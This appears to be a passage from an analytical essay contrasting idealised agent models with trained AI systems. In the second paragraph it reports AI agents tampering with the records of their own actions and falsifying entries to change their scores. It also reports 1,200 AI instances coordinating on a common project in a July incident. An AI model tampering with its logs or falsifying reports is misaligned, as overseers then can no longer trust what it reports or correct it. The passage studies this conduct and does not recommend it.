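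Trained AI systems do not have *unlimited computation*. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested did better with larger reasoning budgets, whereas a logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from more time to think.

Trained AI systems also lack the *sharp boundary* between agent and world that the models assume. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. A model that assumes an agent cannot alter its history, and can change its score only through honest work, leaves out much of what these agents did.

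Whether there is *a single decision-maker* depends on what one counts as the agent. Most of the 1,200 AI instances in the July incident were copies of one model, yet they divided up the work, gave one another assignments and sometimes came into conflict. Modelling them as one agent would leave out their disagreements, while modelling them as many would leave out how readily they took up a common project.

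AI systems have moved closer to the ideal in some of these qualities but not in others. Cycles in preferences became rarer as models grew more capable, and are now so rare in simple tests that the tests can't measure much further improvement. Sensitivity to wording has not declined to a comparable degree. Persistence has probably increased a great deal, since the models of early 2025 gave up measuring blocks after a few attempts and the agents of July 2026 worked on impossible tasks for days. However, the tasks, tools and budgets were too different for a strict comparison. An agent can also become more persistent without its goals becoming more consistent, and the agents in July pursued several aims at once with great energy.
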